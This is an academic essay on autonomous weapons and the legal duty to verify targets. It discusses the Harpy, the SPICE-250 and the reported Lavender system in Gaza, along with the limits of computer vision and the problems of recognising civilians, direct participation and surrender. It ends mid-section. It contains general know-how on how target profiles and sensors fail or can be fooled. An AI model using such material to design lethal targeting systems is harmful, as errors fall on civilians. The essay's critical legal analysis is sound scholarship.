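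### How the Harpy and the SPICE-250 select targets

Sari divides target verification into four elements, which are gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and confirming that the object to be attacked is the right one. When a crew attacks a target that headquarters has already chosen, people are responsible for all four. When a weapon finds its own target, some of these tasks pass to the machine. Sari argues that they cannot all be finished before launch, because the duty to verify concerns the particular object that the weapon will hit. People can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but not whether a vehicle that a sensor later detects is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

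Sari illustrates the division with two Israeli weapons. The Harpy is a loitering munition for destroying air defences. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous" and says operators can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. It flies to an area they have set, circles there while searching for radar emissions, and compares the signature of each emission with a stored library of known hostile air-defence systems. When it finds a match, it dives onto the source, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

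People do the legal work before launch. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, compile the library and set the level of certainty the weapon needs. In flight, the Harpy gathers information by sensing emissions, assesses it by checking how well an emission fits the library, and confirms the individual target by settling on one emitter. Sari considers the machine's share of the work modest for two reasons. The emission that the Harpy senses also defines the category, so it takes hardly any inference to get from the reading to the legal description. And because the weapon strikes as soon as it confirms a match, it does not have to track one object among several.

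A radar signature is still an imperfect guide to whether something is a lawful target. A decoy transmitter can imitate a radar. A signature may also identify the type of radar but not its owner, which matters when both sides use the same equipment, as Russia and Ukraine have with the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system. A radio receiver also cannot detect that a radar is beside a clinic. People have to account for these possibilities when they choose the area and the library. But a civilian lorry, a house or a person on foot does not transmit like an air-defence radar, so none of them can match the profile because of how it looks.

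An air-defence crew can hide from the Harpy by switching off its radar. A newer weapon, described in IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), adds a daylight and infrared camera to the radar seeker, and IAI advertises it for use against "emitting and non-emitting targets". When the weapon relies on the camera alone, it no longer has a signal that defines the target and has to recognise a silent launcher by how it looks.

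The SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, already recognises targets by appearance. According to Rafael, its software learns the characteristics of a type of target before the strike, and the bomb matches its camera images against them on the approach. In standard use, the pilot selects a target type and assigns a particular target to each bomb before release, so a person still chooses what to hit. Rafael has said that users set their own policy on whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack something else, and that automatic selection of a second target could be added later.

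Sari then imagines a wider use, in which operators send a weapon like the SPICE-250 to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery whose positions they do not know. The weapon detects possible targets, classifies them, ranks those that qualify, distributes its attack among them, tracks each chosen vehicle and confirms the match before striking. People still choose the categories, build the profiles, set the threshold and decide which type of target has priority, but they do not choose the individual vehicles.

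| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250 in Sari's wide search |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile a library of signatures; the weapon senses emissions | People build the profiles; the weapon searches the area with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required certainty; the weapon compares the emission with the library | People set the required certainty; the weapon compares an image with learned features |
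| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon can alter its own profiles |
| Confirming the individual target | The weapon, on finding a matching emitter | The weapon, which also ranks the matches and tracks the one it chooses |

The weapon in the right-hand column has a much harder job, although the two columns look alike. A turret and a long barrel are proxies for a howitzer. An excavator with its arm extended may appear to have them from a bad angle. A burnt-out howitzer certainly has them, but destroying a wreck seldom offers any military advantage. As Sari notes, the reliability of the weapon's confirmation therefore depends on how well the learned features match the legal category. Tracking adds another risk, because the weapon may confirm a howitzer, lose it behind a building and start following a tractor on the other side.

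Sari also sees a difficulty in the claim that the weapon learns. If engineers train it before launch and then freeze the profile, the people who approved the profile know which version they approved. But a weapon that adjusts its profile or threshold in flight begins to change the category itself, and nobody has reviewed the result. The ICRC is especially worried about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after an attack begins, because the user may no longer be able to predict what it will strike.

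Sari and the ICRC disagree about what this division of labour means in law. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the user has to assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period of operation. Sari replies that there is no particular object to assess at activation. If the law reserved every part of verification for people, no autonomous weapon could comply, and the ICRC itself does not draw that conclusion. Sari therefore thinks the weapon may do some parts of verification, provided it can do them well enough and the people who plan the attack remain bound by the duty to verify.

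For the Harpy, this disagreement makes little practical difference. If a commander judges in advance that anything transmitting a given signature in a given area is a lawful target, that will nearly always still be true when the weapon strikes. In the wide search, whether the judgement holds also depends on how reliably the software recognises a howitzer. On either view, the weapon needs a category whose members stay lawful targets and look or sound unlike everything else nearby. The ICRC's example is an enemy submarine, which has a sonar signature that a merchant ship is unlikely to match.

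### Applying the method to people

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) suggests how engineers might write a profile for enemy soldiers. The weapon would look for a human-sized infrared heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection characteristic of a firearm, and would treat any match as an enemy soldier. Sparrow offers this to show that identifying troops may be technically possible in some settings. He adds that a weapon would also have to detect nearby civilians and recognise surrender.

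Both measurements are plausible for a sensor. But being warm, human-sized and close to a gun is not a legal ground for attack. Even with flawless sensors, the profile would include:

- police officers, guards and herders who carry rifles;
- armed civil defence workers and military medics;
- a prisoner standing right beside an armed guard;
- a wounded soldier lying next to a dropped rifle;
- someone who has just put a rifle on the ground to surrender;
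- a child who has picked up a weapon, or a parent taking it away;
- the attacker's own troops.

These are all proxy errors. Recognition errors would lead the system to also match people holding metal tools that reflect radar like a gun, such as the sickles that American soldiers mistook for guns in Afghanistan. The profile would also miss lawful targets, including an unarmed army driver and a fighter who is burying a bomb and whose rifle is out of reach.

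An engineer could exclude most herders by narrowing the profile to require camouflage clothing, a helmet and a position near a trench. But *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note by Maya Brehm for Article 36, argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a valid target, even combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. Extra features make a civilian less likely to match, but the profile still lacks the facts that decide a person's status, such as membership of an armed force or the purpose of an act. Camouflage also does little to distinguish the prisoner or the wounded man from soldiers who are still fighting.

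A crude profile might still pick out the enemy quite accurately on a front line that civilians left months ago, where nearly everyone carrying a rifle belongs to one of the two armies. But that accuracy would come mostly from the place, and it would disappear if villagers returned or the attacker's own infantry advanced. Article 36 accepts that weapons that target people might be permissible under existing law where the user had effectively kept civilians out, but points out that soldiers who are hors de combat would still be exposed. It also objects on principle to killing people on the basis of sensor readings, however accurate the weapon is.

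The law also makes it difficult to build a profile that recognises civilians. It defines them as people who are not combatants, so no feature is common to all of them. Sari cites Afina (2024), in *Combat Code Compliance*, a doctoral thesis on AI for targeting, on what this means for designing recognition systems. A programmer can compile examples of civilians, but a person who resembles none of the examples may still be a civilian.

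### Lavender and membership of an armed group

Software can also look for fighters using records instead of cameras. The best-known reported case is Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. It reportedly turns a legal category, membership of an enemy armed group, into a score. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it produces names and people order the strikes.

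Six Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, said that the Lavender software learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, they said. Abraham took examples of possible inputs from a book in which the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit described a similar machine. The examples included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often.

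A man might do all of these things because he is hiding from an army, or because the army has bombed his home and he now moves between relatives with a borrowed phone. War makes such behaviour more common among civilians, which weakens it as evidence when the army relies on it most.

Abraham's sources said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a random sample of several hundred names by hand and finding that about 90 per cent were correct. At its peak the system marked some 37,000 people, though the number depended on the score the army required. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly marked, but the army did not necessarily attack them all. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover relays reports that the army used Lavender to order strikes on "thousands" of targets.

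According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the software could mistakenly mark someone who had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited a member's phone. In both cases a correct record became attached to the wrong person, as happened with the hospital in Kunduz. The article also described mistakes in the category itself. One source said the training data included some civil defence workers because the people who prepared it had used "Hamas operative" loosely. A system trained in this way will mark more people like them, and reviewers who use the same loose definition will count the results as correct.

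The 10 per cent figure therefore measures agreement with the army's own idea of an operative, which may differ from the legal category. Under the ICRC's guidance, someone who keeps accounts for an armed group and has no combat function is a civilian. Lavender could accurately identify this person as a member of the group, and the reviewer could confirm it, but under that guidance the person would still be protected. Governments that treat membership alone as enough to make someone a lawful target would disagree, but they too would have to define membership before anyone could calculate an error rate.

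Human review reportedly added little. In an extract that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. That check would catch a woman using a phone registered to a militant, but not the militant's brother or a man with the same name. In Sari's terms, people formally kept the final confirmation of the individual, but they checked almost nothing except the target's sex.

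The army disputes this account. The Inquirer reports that the army says the software is only advisory and that people make the key targeting decisions. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, the army described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. Nover notes that it did not deny that Lavender exists. If analysts investigated each name independently, the 10 per cent figure would apply to the names they started with, and the share of mistaken strikes could be much lower. The officers' description of 20-second checks is evidence against that, but it comes from anonymous sources, and neither side has published data that would settle the question.

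Later work has mostly supported the critics. Human Rights Watch (2024) called the ratings "problematic and risky". Kurz (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found Lavender violates the law of armed conflict. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues more broadly that AI targeting in Gaza generated targets at unprecedented speed and gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Anadolu Agency (2026), summarising that article, reports that the army said it had struck 15,000 targets by the 35th day of the war. That is about 430 a day, including targets of every kind, many of which would have had nothing to do with Lavender. Checking each target carefully at that rate would require a very large staff, whatever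 software had suggested it.

### How well can software recognise things from the air?

Sparrow's 2015 account of computer vision is now out of date as a general description. He wrote that even the most sophisticated systems could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving platform, in natural light and varied surroundings. Sari describes Project Maven, an American military programme that applies computer vision to drone video and satellite images to detect, classify and track objects. The accuracy of such systems depends heavily on the conditions, and manufacturers' claims can be hard to use as evidence of it. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) advertises "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" but gives no rate of correct or false matches.

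The farther a camera is from a target, the less detail it records. Suppose a drone camera produces an image 4,000 pixels wide and looks straight down on a strip of ground 400 metres across. Each pixel covers 10 centimetres. A person's shoulders span about five pixels. A rifle one metre long and five centimetres thick is ten pixels long and half a pixel thick, so it may blend into the ground beside it. A coloured armband 10 centimetres wide is one pixel wide, though it may be the only visible difference between two armies in similar camouflage.

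If the camera zooms in to a strip 40 metres across, the shoulders span 50 pixels, the rifle is 100 pixels long and the armband is ten pixels wide. This gives the software much more detail about the person, but the image covers only a hundredth as much ground. As with the drone operators who zoomed in before firing, the camera no longer shows anyone approaching from outside the frame. The weapon could switch between the two views, which takes time, or carry a second camera, which adds weight and cost.

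More pixels do not help if something is in the way. A tree can hide a person completely, and a person's body can hide a slung rifle. A camera directly overhead may show a helmet and shoulders but not a badge on the chest. An infrared camera can find a warm body in the dark, but it does not record the colour of a uniform. Smoke and dust may leave only part of an outline. The enemy will also try to make recognition harder, for example by hanging nets over vehicles or welding metal cages to them, so that their shape no longer matches the one the software learned.

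A single accuracy figure can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Suppose engineers test a system on 900 clear images and 100 smoky ones, and it is right about 98 per cent of the clear images and 60 per cent of the smoky ones. Its overall accuracy is 94.2 per cent, but in a battle where smoke covers most of the ground, its accuracy will be much closer to 60 per cent. Accuracy can also fall when an army trains a system in one country and uses it in another with different soil, buildings and civilian vehicles. The ICRC therefore expects users to understand how their weapon's sensors and algorithms respond to darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures. They need separate results for the conditions they expect to meet, including for the civilian objects that the weapon should ignore.

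They also need to know how consistent the system is. As a weapon approaches a vehicle, the angle and light change, so its sensor records many slightly different images of the same scene. The software might recognise a howitzer in one frame and classify it as a lorry in the next, and a test that uses a single image of each vehicle would not reveal this.

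## Why do conduct and intent resist being written as rules?

A howitzer is a lawful target because of what it is, so a weapon that gets better at recognising howitzers also gets better at identifying lawful targets. A civilian becomes a lawful target only while taking part in the fighting, which depends on what that person is doing and why. Cameras record movements, and the same movement can be part of very different acts.

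Melzer's three criteria for direct participation nevertheless look easy to program. An act has to meet all of them, so a programmer can join them with "and":

```
takes_part(person, time) =
    the person is engaged in an act at that time
    and HARM(act)    the act is likely to cause harm of the required kind
    and CAUSE(act)   the act leads directly to that harm
    and NEXUS(act)   the act's purpose is to help one side against the other
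```

Being engaged in an act includes preparing for it, travelling to it and returning from it. This is an accurate enough summary of the guidance. A computer could evaluate it almost instantly if given the three values, but supplying them is difficult.

Setting HARM to "true" requires a forecast. If a man is digging beside a road at night, a sensor may detect the digging and perhaps a metal object, but the weapon would also have to establish that the object is a bomb and that soldiers, or people protected from attack, are likely to pass.

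Whether an act is a close enough cause of harm depends on what happens elsewhere. In Melzer's guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly participating in hostilities. A civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the war zone, is not, because the link to any particular harm is too remote. The lorries and their loads may be identical, so the weapon would need information about where each lorry is going and what will happen to its load there.

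NEXUS is the hardest. Suppose a camera records the ICRC's weapons thief cutting the fence of the base, carrying rifles to a van and driving away. HARM and CAUSE may be true whoever ends up with the rifles, because the theft weakens the base. NEXUS depends on whether the thief took the rifles to sell them or to supply the enemy, which the recording may not show.

A programmer can write the central rule for the requisitioned truck in one line, allowing an attack only while the truck is carrying soldiers to the front. Anyone who looked in the back could check whether it was. But a camera overhead shows only a canvas cover, and an infrared sensor that detected twenty warm bodies beneath it could not distinguish a platoon from several families. The weapon therefore cannot measure what the rule depends on, whereas in the thief's case there may be nothing at the scene to measure.

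The ICRC concludes that judgements about whether a person is protected "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values" that could go into a target profile. The same paper also makes a milder claim, that the definitions of a combatant and a military objective resist being *entirely* reduced to a formula. The milder claim is easier to defend, because the four lines above do set out what an attacker has to find out, though they give no method for doing so.

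Naming the variables can make that gap easy to miss. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, borrows the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for labels that describe what a programmer hopes code will do. Sharkey's main example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for software that would govern a robot's use of force. It includes a variable for guilt, a number that rises with each perceived ethical violation and disables the weapon at a set level, which Sharkey compares to a thermostat. He also objects that the design relies on systems nobody had yet built for all its information about the world, and has no means of its own to tell a baby from a wounded soldier. A variable called NEXUS has the same weakness.

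### A missing rule and a missing ability

People who argue that conduct and intent cannot be programmed may mean that nobody can write an explicit rule that picks out exactly the civilians who are taking part in hostilities, or that no trained system could pick them out reliably. The second claim does not follow from the first. Nobody has written a satisfactory rule for telling one human face from another, yet phones recognise their owners' faces because engineers trained the software on examples.

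Whether or not anyone can write a rule, a weapon also cannot separate lawful targets from protected people when both look the same to its sensors. Suppose 100 thefts from military bases look the same to every available sensor, and in 30 of them the thief is supplying the enemy. A weapon that strikes every thief will kill 70 protected people, and one that strikes none will miss 30 lawful targets. More training would not help, because the inputs are the same in both kinds of case. A human watching the same screen could do no better. An intercepted phone call or the van's next stop might separate some of the cases, but it would help both the person and the machine.

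The example of the thief is therefore weaker evidence against machines than it first appears. It shows that there are lawful targets that neither people nor machines can identify from the scene alone. Any advantage people have comes from being able to do more than watch and shoot, such as stopping the van and questioning the driver.

### The missing definition of a civilian

Sharkey explains that a computer can carry out any procedure that can be written in a programming language, much as a knitter follows a pattern, but the programmer has to specify every element in enough detail. He writes that the law does not define civilians in enough detail for this, because the 1949 Geneva Convention requires common sense and the 1977 Protocol defines only who is not a civilian.

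A computer can apply a negative definition, such as "a civilian is anyone who is not a combatant", if it has a list of combatants. Uniforms serve as a rough list when the enemy is a uniformed army, but there is no such list for insurgents in ordinary clothes. A civilian can also lose protection for an afternoon without joining an armed group.

One answer is that a weapon need not recognise civilians at all. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), Wood applies the presumption of civilian status to software. A cautious program could treat everyone out of uniform as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that the person was taking part in hostilities. It would then need a good description of only some of the people who may be attacked, and none of the people who may not. Many lawful targets would escape, but letting them escape breaks no rule of targeting law.

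The other answer is that a trained system needs examples instead of a definition. This gets around Sharkey's point about programming languages, but someone still has to label the examples. Two competent people will agree on which photographs show a howitzer, but they may well disagree about a man who cooks for a militia or a shopkeeper who warns fighters that a patrol is coming, because lawyers disagree about what counts as participating in hostilities. There is therefore a shortage of agreed answers to train and test on. Software trained on one government's labels will reproduce that government's reading of the law, along with any loose labelling, as Lavender reportedly did.

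Sharkey had two further arguments, and the first, about sensors, is outdated. He wrote in 2012 that sensors might reveal that something was a human but not much else, while Wood writes that machines can already tell whether clothing matches an enemy uniform. The second was about common sense. Sharkey suspected, without offering a proof, that human-level discrimination might be "computationally intractable", meaning that no practical amount of computing would be enough. He allowed in a footnote that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind, but said there was no research result to the contrary. Systems that can describe an unfamiliar photograph in sentences are at least a partial result of that kind, though describing a photograph is easier than judging what the people in it intend.

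### Working out what someone means to do

The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello argue that where an attacker cannot assume that everyone present is a combatant, telling who is one "frequently requires the attribution of intention". Human Rights Watch quotes them in its case for a ban, *Losing Humanity* (2012), and gives an example. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. A human soldier could understand the mother's fear and the children's game, but an autonomous weapon might detect only one person running towards it and two others who are armed.

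Guarini and Bello add that a system without emotions could not draw on its own states to predict what other people will feel or do. This part of their argument has weakened most. Consulting one's own feelings is only one way to predict behaviour. A vet can tell that a horse is about to kick without knowing what it is like to be a horse. Language models can read an account of the scene with the toy guns and explain why the mother is running, whether or not they feel anything.

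The law also requires attackers to know less about a person's state of mind than the argument suggests. Melzer distinguishes the purpose of an act from the person's state of mind. A man who plants a bomb for an armed group because he needs the money is still participating in hostilities, since the bomb's purpose is to hit a military convoy. According to Melzer, attackers must infer that purpose from objectively verifiable facts, such as where the bomb is, who uses the road and who supplied the explosives. Sensors can measure some of these, but the supplier's name will usually come from an informant or an intercepted message.

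The other difficulty Guarini and Bello raise, deciding what is relevant, is harder to dismiss. Artificial intelligence researchers call it the *frame problem*. The term originally referred to the problem of telling a program everything that stays the same when one thing changes. Here it has the broader sense of working out which of countless facts about a situation matter. Outside the military debate, *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that a robot must solve the frame problem in moral settings, and infer what the people around it believe and intend, before it can behave ethically. Even in the paper's deliberately simple scenario, obeying a few ethical rules turns out to be surprisingly complex.

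With the toy guns, the relevant facts could include the children's height, whether anyone is laughing, which way the mother is looking, whether someone fired from that street yesterday, and whether it is a holiday when children are given toys. No programmer could complete the list. In Afghanistan, the soldiers who shot at the grass-cutters had given too much weight to one relevant fact, that insurgents had attacked from the same place before.

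A trained system does not need the list, because training gives weight to whatever features predicted the labels in its examples. This is an advance on the programs of 2012. But a feature that mattered in training, like the mud around the howitzers, may mean nothing in another town.

Large language models are better placed because they draw on a great deal of general knowledge about mothers, children and holidays. But the writer of a case such as "A frightened mother runs after two children with toy guns" has already solved most of the relevance problem by choosing the words *frightened*, *mother* and *toy*. A weapon's camera supplies only a few hundred pixels of someone running, from which the system has to work out that the size of the other two figures matters more than the shape of what they are holding.

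High marks on written questions about targeting law would therefore show that a model can apply the law to facts it is given, but not that it can find the facts itself. A more direct test for weapons would start from raw footage taken at realistic distances and include pairs of scenes that look alike but differ legally. It would count false strikes separately from missed targets, because otherwise a system that never fired would score well wherever lawful targets were rare. Some scenes should be impossible to judge from the footage, to test whether the system holds its fire or guesses.

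### Rules that depend on the person applying them

Suchman is an anthropologist who has studied artificial intelligence and how people use machines since the 1980s. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a paper for a UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, Suchman (2016) argues that conduct and intent are hard to write as rules because "rule" means something different in an army than in a computer. An algorithm needs an unambiguous condition and an action to take when the condition is met. A military order is deliberately less specific, because its writer cannot know the circumstances in advance and relies on soldiers to work out what it requires when they get there.

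Soldiers at a checkpoint may have orders to watch for vehicles behaving suspiciously. A van that stops short of the barrier and turns round may be suspicious on an ordinary day, but on market day, when the queue is an hour long, half the vans may do it. The soldiers can see the queue, so nobody has to amend the order. Suchman thinks general rules are useful to competent people because they leave room for this kind of judgement. She argues that the law of armed conflict works in the same way, and presupposes an awareness of the situation that it "does not, and cannot, fully specify".

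This is good support for the claim that no explicit rule captures the category. If the law leaves part of its content to be worked out on the spot, any version a programmer writes beforehand will be incomplete.

Suchman writes in a footnote that machine learning does not solve the problem, because learning algorithms still depend on data in specified formats, whereas a person can draw on anything that happens to be there. The point has weakened since 2016, because a single model can now take in images, sound and text together and respond to things in them that nobody told it to look for. But a weapon still has only the sensors fitted to it. It cannot smell diesel, ask a shopkeeper who owns the van, or walk round to the other side of a wall. Drone crews are limited in much the same way. The crew that followed the convoy in Uruzgan for four hours had little to go on except video and radio messages.

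Suchman's paper also makes a stronger objection to the case for trained systems, which she takes from David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s for a shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas distinguished two properties that people often call "reliability". A program is correct if it does what its specification says, but it is reliable in use only if the specification also suits the conditions the program meets. Simulations can test correctness. Suchman argues that to establish reliability in use, engineers need repeated trials in conditions close to the real ones, or experience of the system in operation, and that neither is possible for a complex weapon whose mistakes kill people.

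This argument applies whether a human or a training procedure wrote the rule, so advances in machine learning do not answer it. A trained system might still work, but its builders would find it very hard to know that it would. That uncertainty is not very different from failure for a commander who must be satisfied that a weapon's strikes will be lawful before activating it.

Wars now generate enormous quantities of drone footage, which engineers can use for realistic tests without firing anything. This footage helps a good deal with recognising tanks and trenches, but much less with recognising participation in hostilities, because footage of a man being followed and killed seldom comes with a reliable record of what he had been doing. An enemy that learns which cues the system uses will also change its behaviour, making last year's footage a poor guide. Suchman makes a similar point about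 opponents who "work hard and ingeniously" to defeat assumptions about how they will behave.

She overstated her case in 2016 when she said that artificial intelligence had made no progress at all on situational awareness in unpredictable surroundings, and advances since then have made that assessment out of date. Her demand that those who propose such weapons should carry the burden of proof does not depend on it. She also excludes defensive weapons that respond to an unambiguous signal from an uninhabited object, so her argument does not apply to Phalanx.

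### Does targeting require moral judgement?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection that better technology could not remove. John Danaher sets out their argument step by step in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
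2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

They mostly defend the second premise, relying on philosophers such as John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy. McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Dancy thinks moral judgement always responds to the particular case and does not rest on general principles. For example, it seems wrong to follow the rule "do not lie" when someone who wants to hurt your friend asks where your friend is hiding.

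Danaher finds this view of morality somewhat plausible, though he is not certain of it. He mainly attacks the first premise. In machine learning, the programmer supplies a method for inferring patterns from large sets of sample cases, rather than a list of moral principles. If that works, a machine could make sound judgements that no one has codified, as McDowell's virtuous person does. Danaher also mentions that a computer might emulate a human brain, which would not need a list of principles either. He advises against claims about what artificial intelligence can never do, because they "have a tendency to be disproven". The first premise looks weaker now than when he wrote that eleven years ago.

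Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that a machine would hit the wrong people more often. Purves and colleagues recognise that a weapon can get the facts wrong, make the wrong moral judgement, or carry out a sound decision badly, for instance too late. They concede that machines might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution than people. Danaher imagines a soldier with good moral judgement who selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to argue that the people living nearby should prefer the soldier.

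Purves and colleagues also argue in reply that those who kill in war must act for the right moral reasons, and that a machine cannot do this however well it performs. They accept that other considerations could outweigh this ethical objection to machines killing people. The objection does not bear on whether a machine can tell who is taking part in the fighting.

It is also doubtful that the definition of direct participation requires much moral judgement. Whether a civilian is a lookout for a mortar crew is a question of fact and law, and someone with poor moral judgement can answer it correctly. Moral judgement matters more in proportionality, where someone has to decide how many civilian deaths would be excessive. The ICRC also calls the definitions of a combatant and a military objective "values-based". This is plausible for objects, because a commander has to judge what counts as a definite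 military advantage. But in the case of the thief at the base, better moral judgement would not help someone who had only the same video.

### Sending the weapon only where the rule is simple

Lawyers who oppose a ban often accept much of this but deny that it matters. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that some conceivable autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, but that others would be unlawful only when used in a way that broke the rules on attacks. On this view, the owner of a weapon that cannot recognise direct participation may use it only where that ability is not needed, just as the owner of a weapon that does not work in fog may use it only in clear conditions. They add that a ban based on speculation about future designs could rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones.

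This is a strong reply to anyone who argues that no such weapon is lawful because no rule captures every case. The law does not require a weapon to handle situations it will not encounter. In the open sea, or on a front line without civilians, most of the hard cases described above do not arise, and the commander can establish that before launch. The reply is much weaker for a war in which fighters live among civilians, because there it amounts to agreeing that the weapon should mostly not be used.

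Wood tries to extend it to those wars. He grants that when nobody is fighting, a weapon will probably be practically unable to tell irregular fighters from civilians, and says the same is true of soldiers. Serving as a lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to combat units and laying bombs can all amount to direct participation, and all can be hard to detect. But some participation is visible, and a weapon could check whether a person is armed and, if so, aiming at friendly troops or at people protected from attack. Wood regards both checks as object recognition tasks, and thinks that strikes based on them are unlikely to hit anyone the law protects.

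In terms of the formula, Wood replaces the full test with a simpler one that is meant to be true only when the full test is true. The simpler test misses the lookout and the man with the phone, but it could still be useful if nearly everyone who passes it is participating.

How closely Wood's simpler test tracks direct participation depends on the place. On a street where a militia is attacking an army patrol, someone aiming a rifle at the patrol is almost certainly participating. In a town with looters, feuding families and nervous shopkeepers, people aim rifles at each other for other reasons. An armed robber who points a gun at a civilian meets Wood's test, though the robbery has no belligerent nexus. So does a father aiming at looters in his house, if the weapon classifies the looters as protected civilians, which legally they may be. Under Melzer's guidance, defending oneself or others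 against unlawful violence is not direct participation. Wood's test still depends on belligerent nexus, which no sensor can measure, because it assumes why people in that area point guns.

Wood's most contentious example concerns errors that a commander knows about in advance. An enemy command centre in a city holds mostly soldiers and five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. Wood stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises combat dress well and weapons less well. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five of the civilians. Wood argues that because the drone would kill fewer civilians, using it would be lawful and choosing the bomb would be unlawful.

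A critic can object that the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect of destroying the building, whereas the drone picks out the cleaner and shoots. Wood replies that only people can carry out an attack. The commander has directed an attack at the command centre, and the drone, like a shell in flight, executes a process. On this view, the cleaner's death is incidental harm in both cases.

The ICRC instead counts a separate attack each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, with each attack beginning when a human activates the weapon. A commander who expects the drone to shoot three cleaners would then be expecting three attacks on civilians, and killing fewer people than the bomb would not make those attacks lawful. States have not settled which reading is right. Wood's reading would treat the cleaners' deaths as incidental, but a commander who told soldiers to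 shoot anyone in the building holding a long object could hardly describe the deaths that way. Wood could answer that soldiers make choices and drones do not, but it would be strange if replacing the soldiers with something less able to tell a mop from a rifle made the same instruction easier to justify. The ICRC's reading is also awkward, since it could rule out the drone but leave the commander free to use the bomb, which kills more people.

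Simplifying the test also works better for starting an attack than for ending one. Opening fire on a patrol is conspicuous. Under Melzer's guidance, the shooter's participation ends after they return from the attack, for example once they have put away or hidden the rifle and resumed other activities. A weapon tracking the shooter home would detect a figure going behind a house and coming out without a rifle, perhaps carrying a bucket. Answering Wood's two questions would not establish whether this person is a civilian again, a fighter fetching water for the others, or someone other than the shooter.

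## Why is surrender or a disabling wound harder to detect than an enemy?

A soldier who has just surrendered has the same uniform, body heat and position as a minute earlier, and may still have a rifle slung across the chest, so a target profile built from those features will still match. The change is in the soldier's actions and intentions or, after a disabling wound, in what the soldier can still do.

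The debate over autonomous weapons had paid almost no attention to surrender before Sparrow wrote *Twenty Seconds to Comply* in 2015. He argued that even if a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, it might still attack people who had surrendered, for two reasons. It has to detect what people are doing as well as what they are, for instance that they have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up. It also has to interpret those actions, whose meaning varies between countries and kinds of unit. Sparrow saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do both, but expected the task to stay difficult for "perhaps the next several decades".

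### Seeing what someone is doing

The part of the argument about perception has become outdated faster. In 2017 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released OpenPose, software that locates the joints of several people at once in live video. A program can then detect raised hands by checking whether the wrists are above the shoulders. General-purpose AI models that accept video can now describe a man putting down a rifle. Kryńska (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Rule of Surrender*, pointed out that phones could already tell faces apart, and concluded that making a weapon suspend an attack when someone lays down arms did not look like "an insurmountable challenge".

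She is probably right about a clear view at close range. But a phone compares a face held at arm's length with one that the owner recorded beforehand, and a weapon has neither the close view nor the earlier recording. If each pixel in a camera's image covers ten centimetres of ground, a forearm is about one pixel thick. The angle matters too, because raised hands are a signal to someone standing in front. From directly overhead, raised arms look like two small patches beside the head, whereas arms held out sideways show their full length.

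The software may also have very little time to recognise a surrender. A small attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second. If a soldier notices it at 50 metres and raises both hands, the software has less than two seconds to detect the movement, rule out other explanations and turn the drone away. A weapon that circles before attacking can observe for longer and from a better angle, though it may use up its battery or lose its target.

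Engineers can easily make training examples by filming actors surrendering in any light and from any height, but examples of real surrenders are much scarcer, and frightened people do not surrender the way actors do. One may have a broken arm, another may be holding up a phone or a piece of cloth, and a third may stay on the ground because standing would draw fire from both sides.

### What the gesture means

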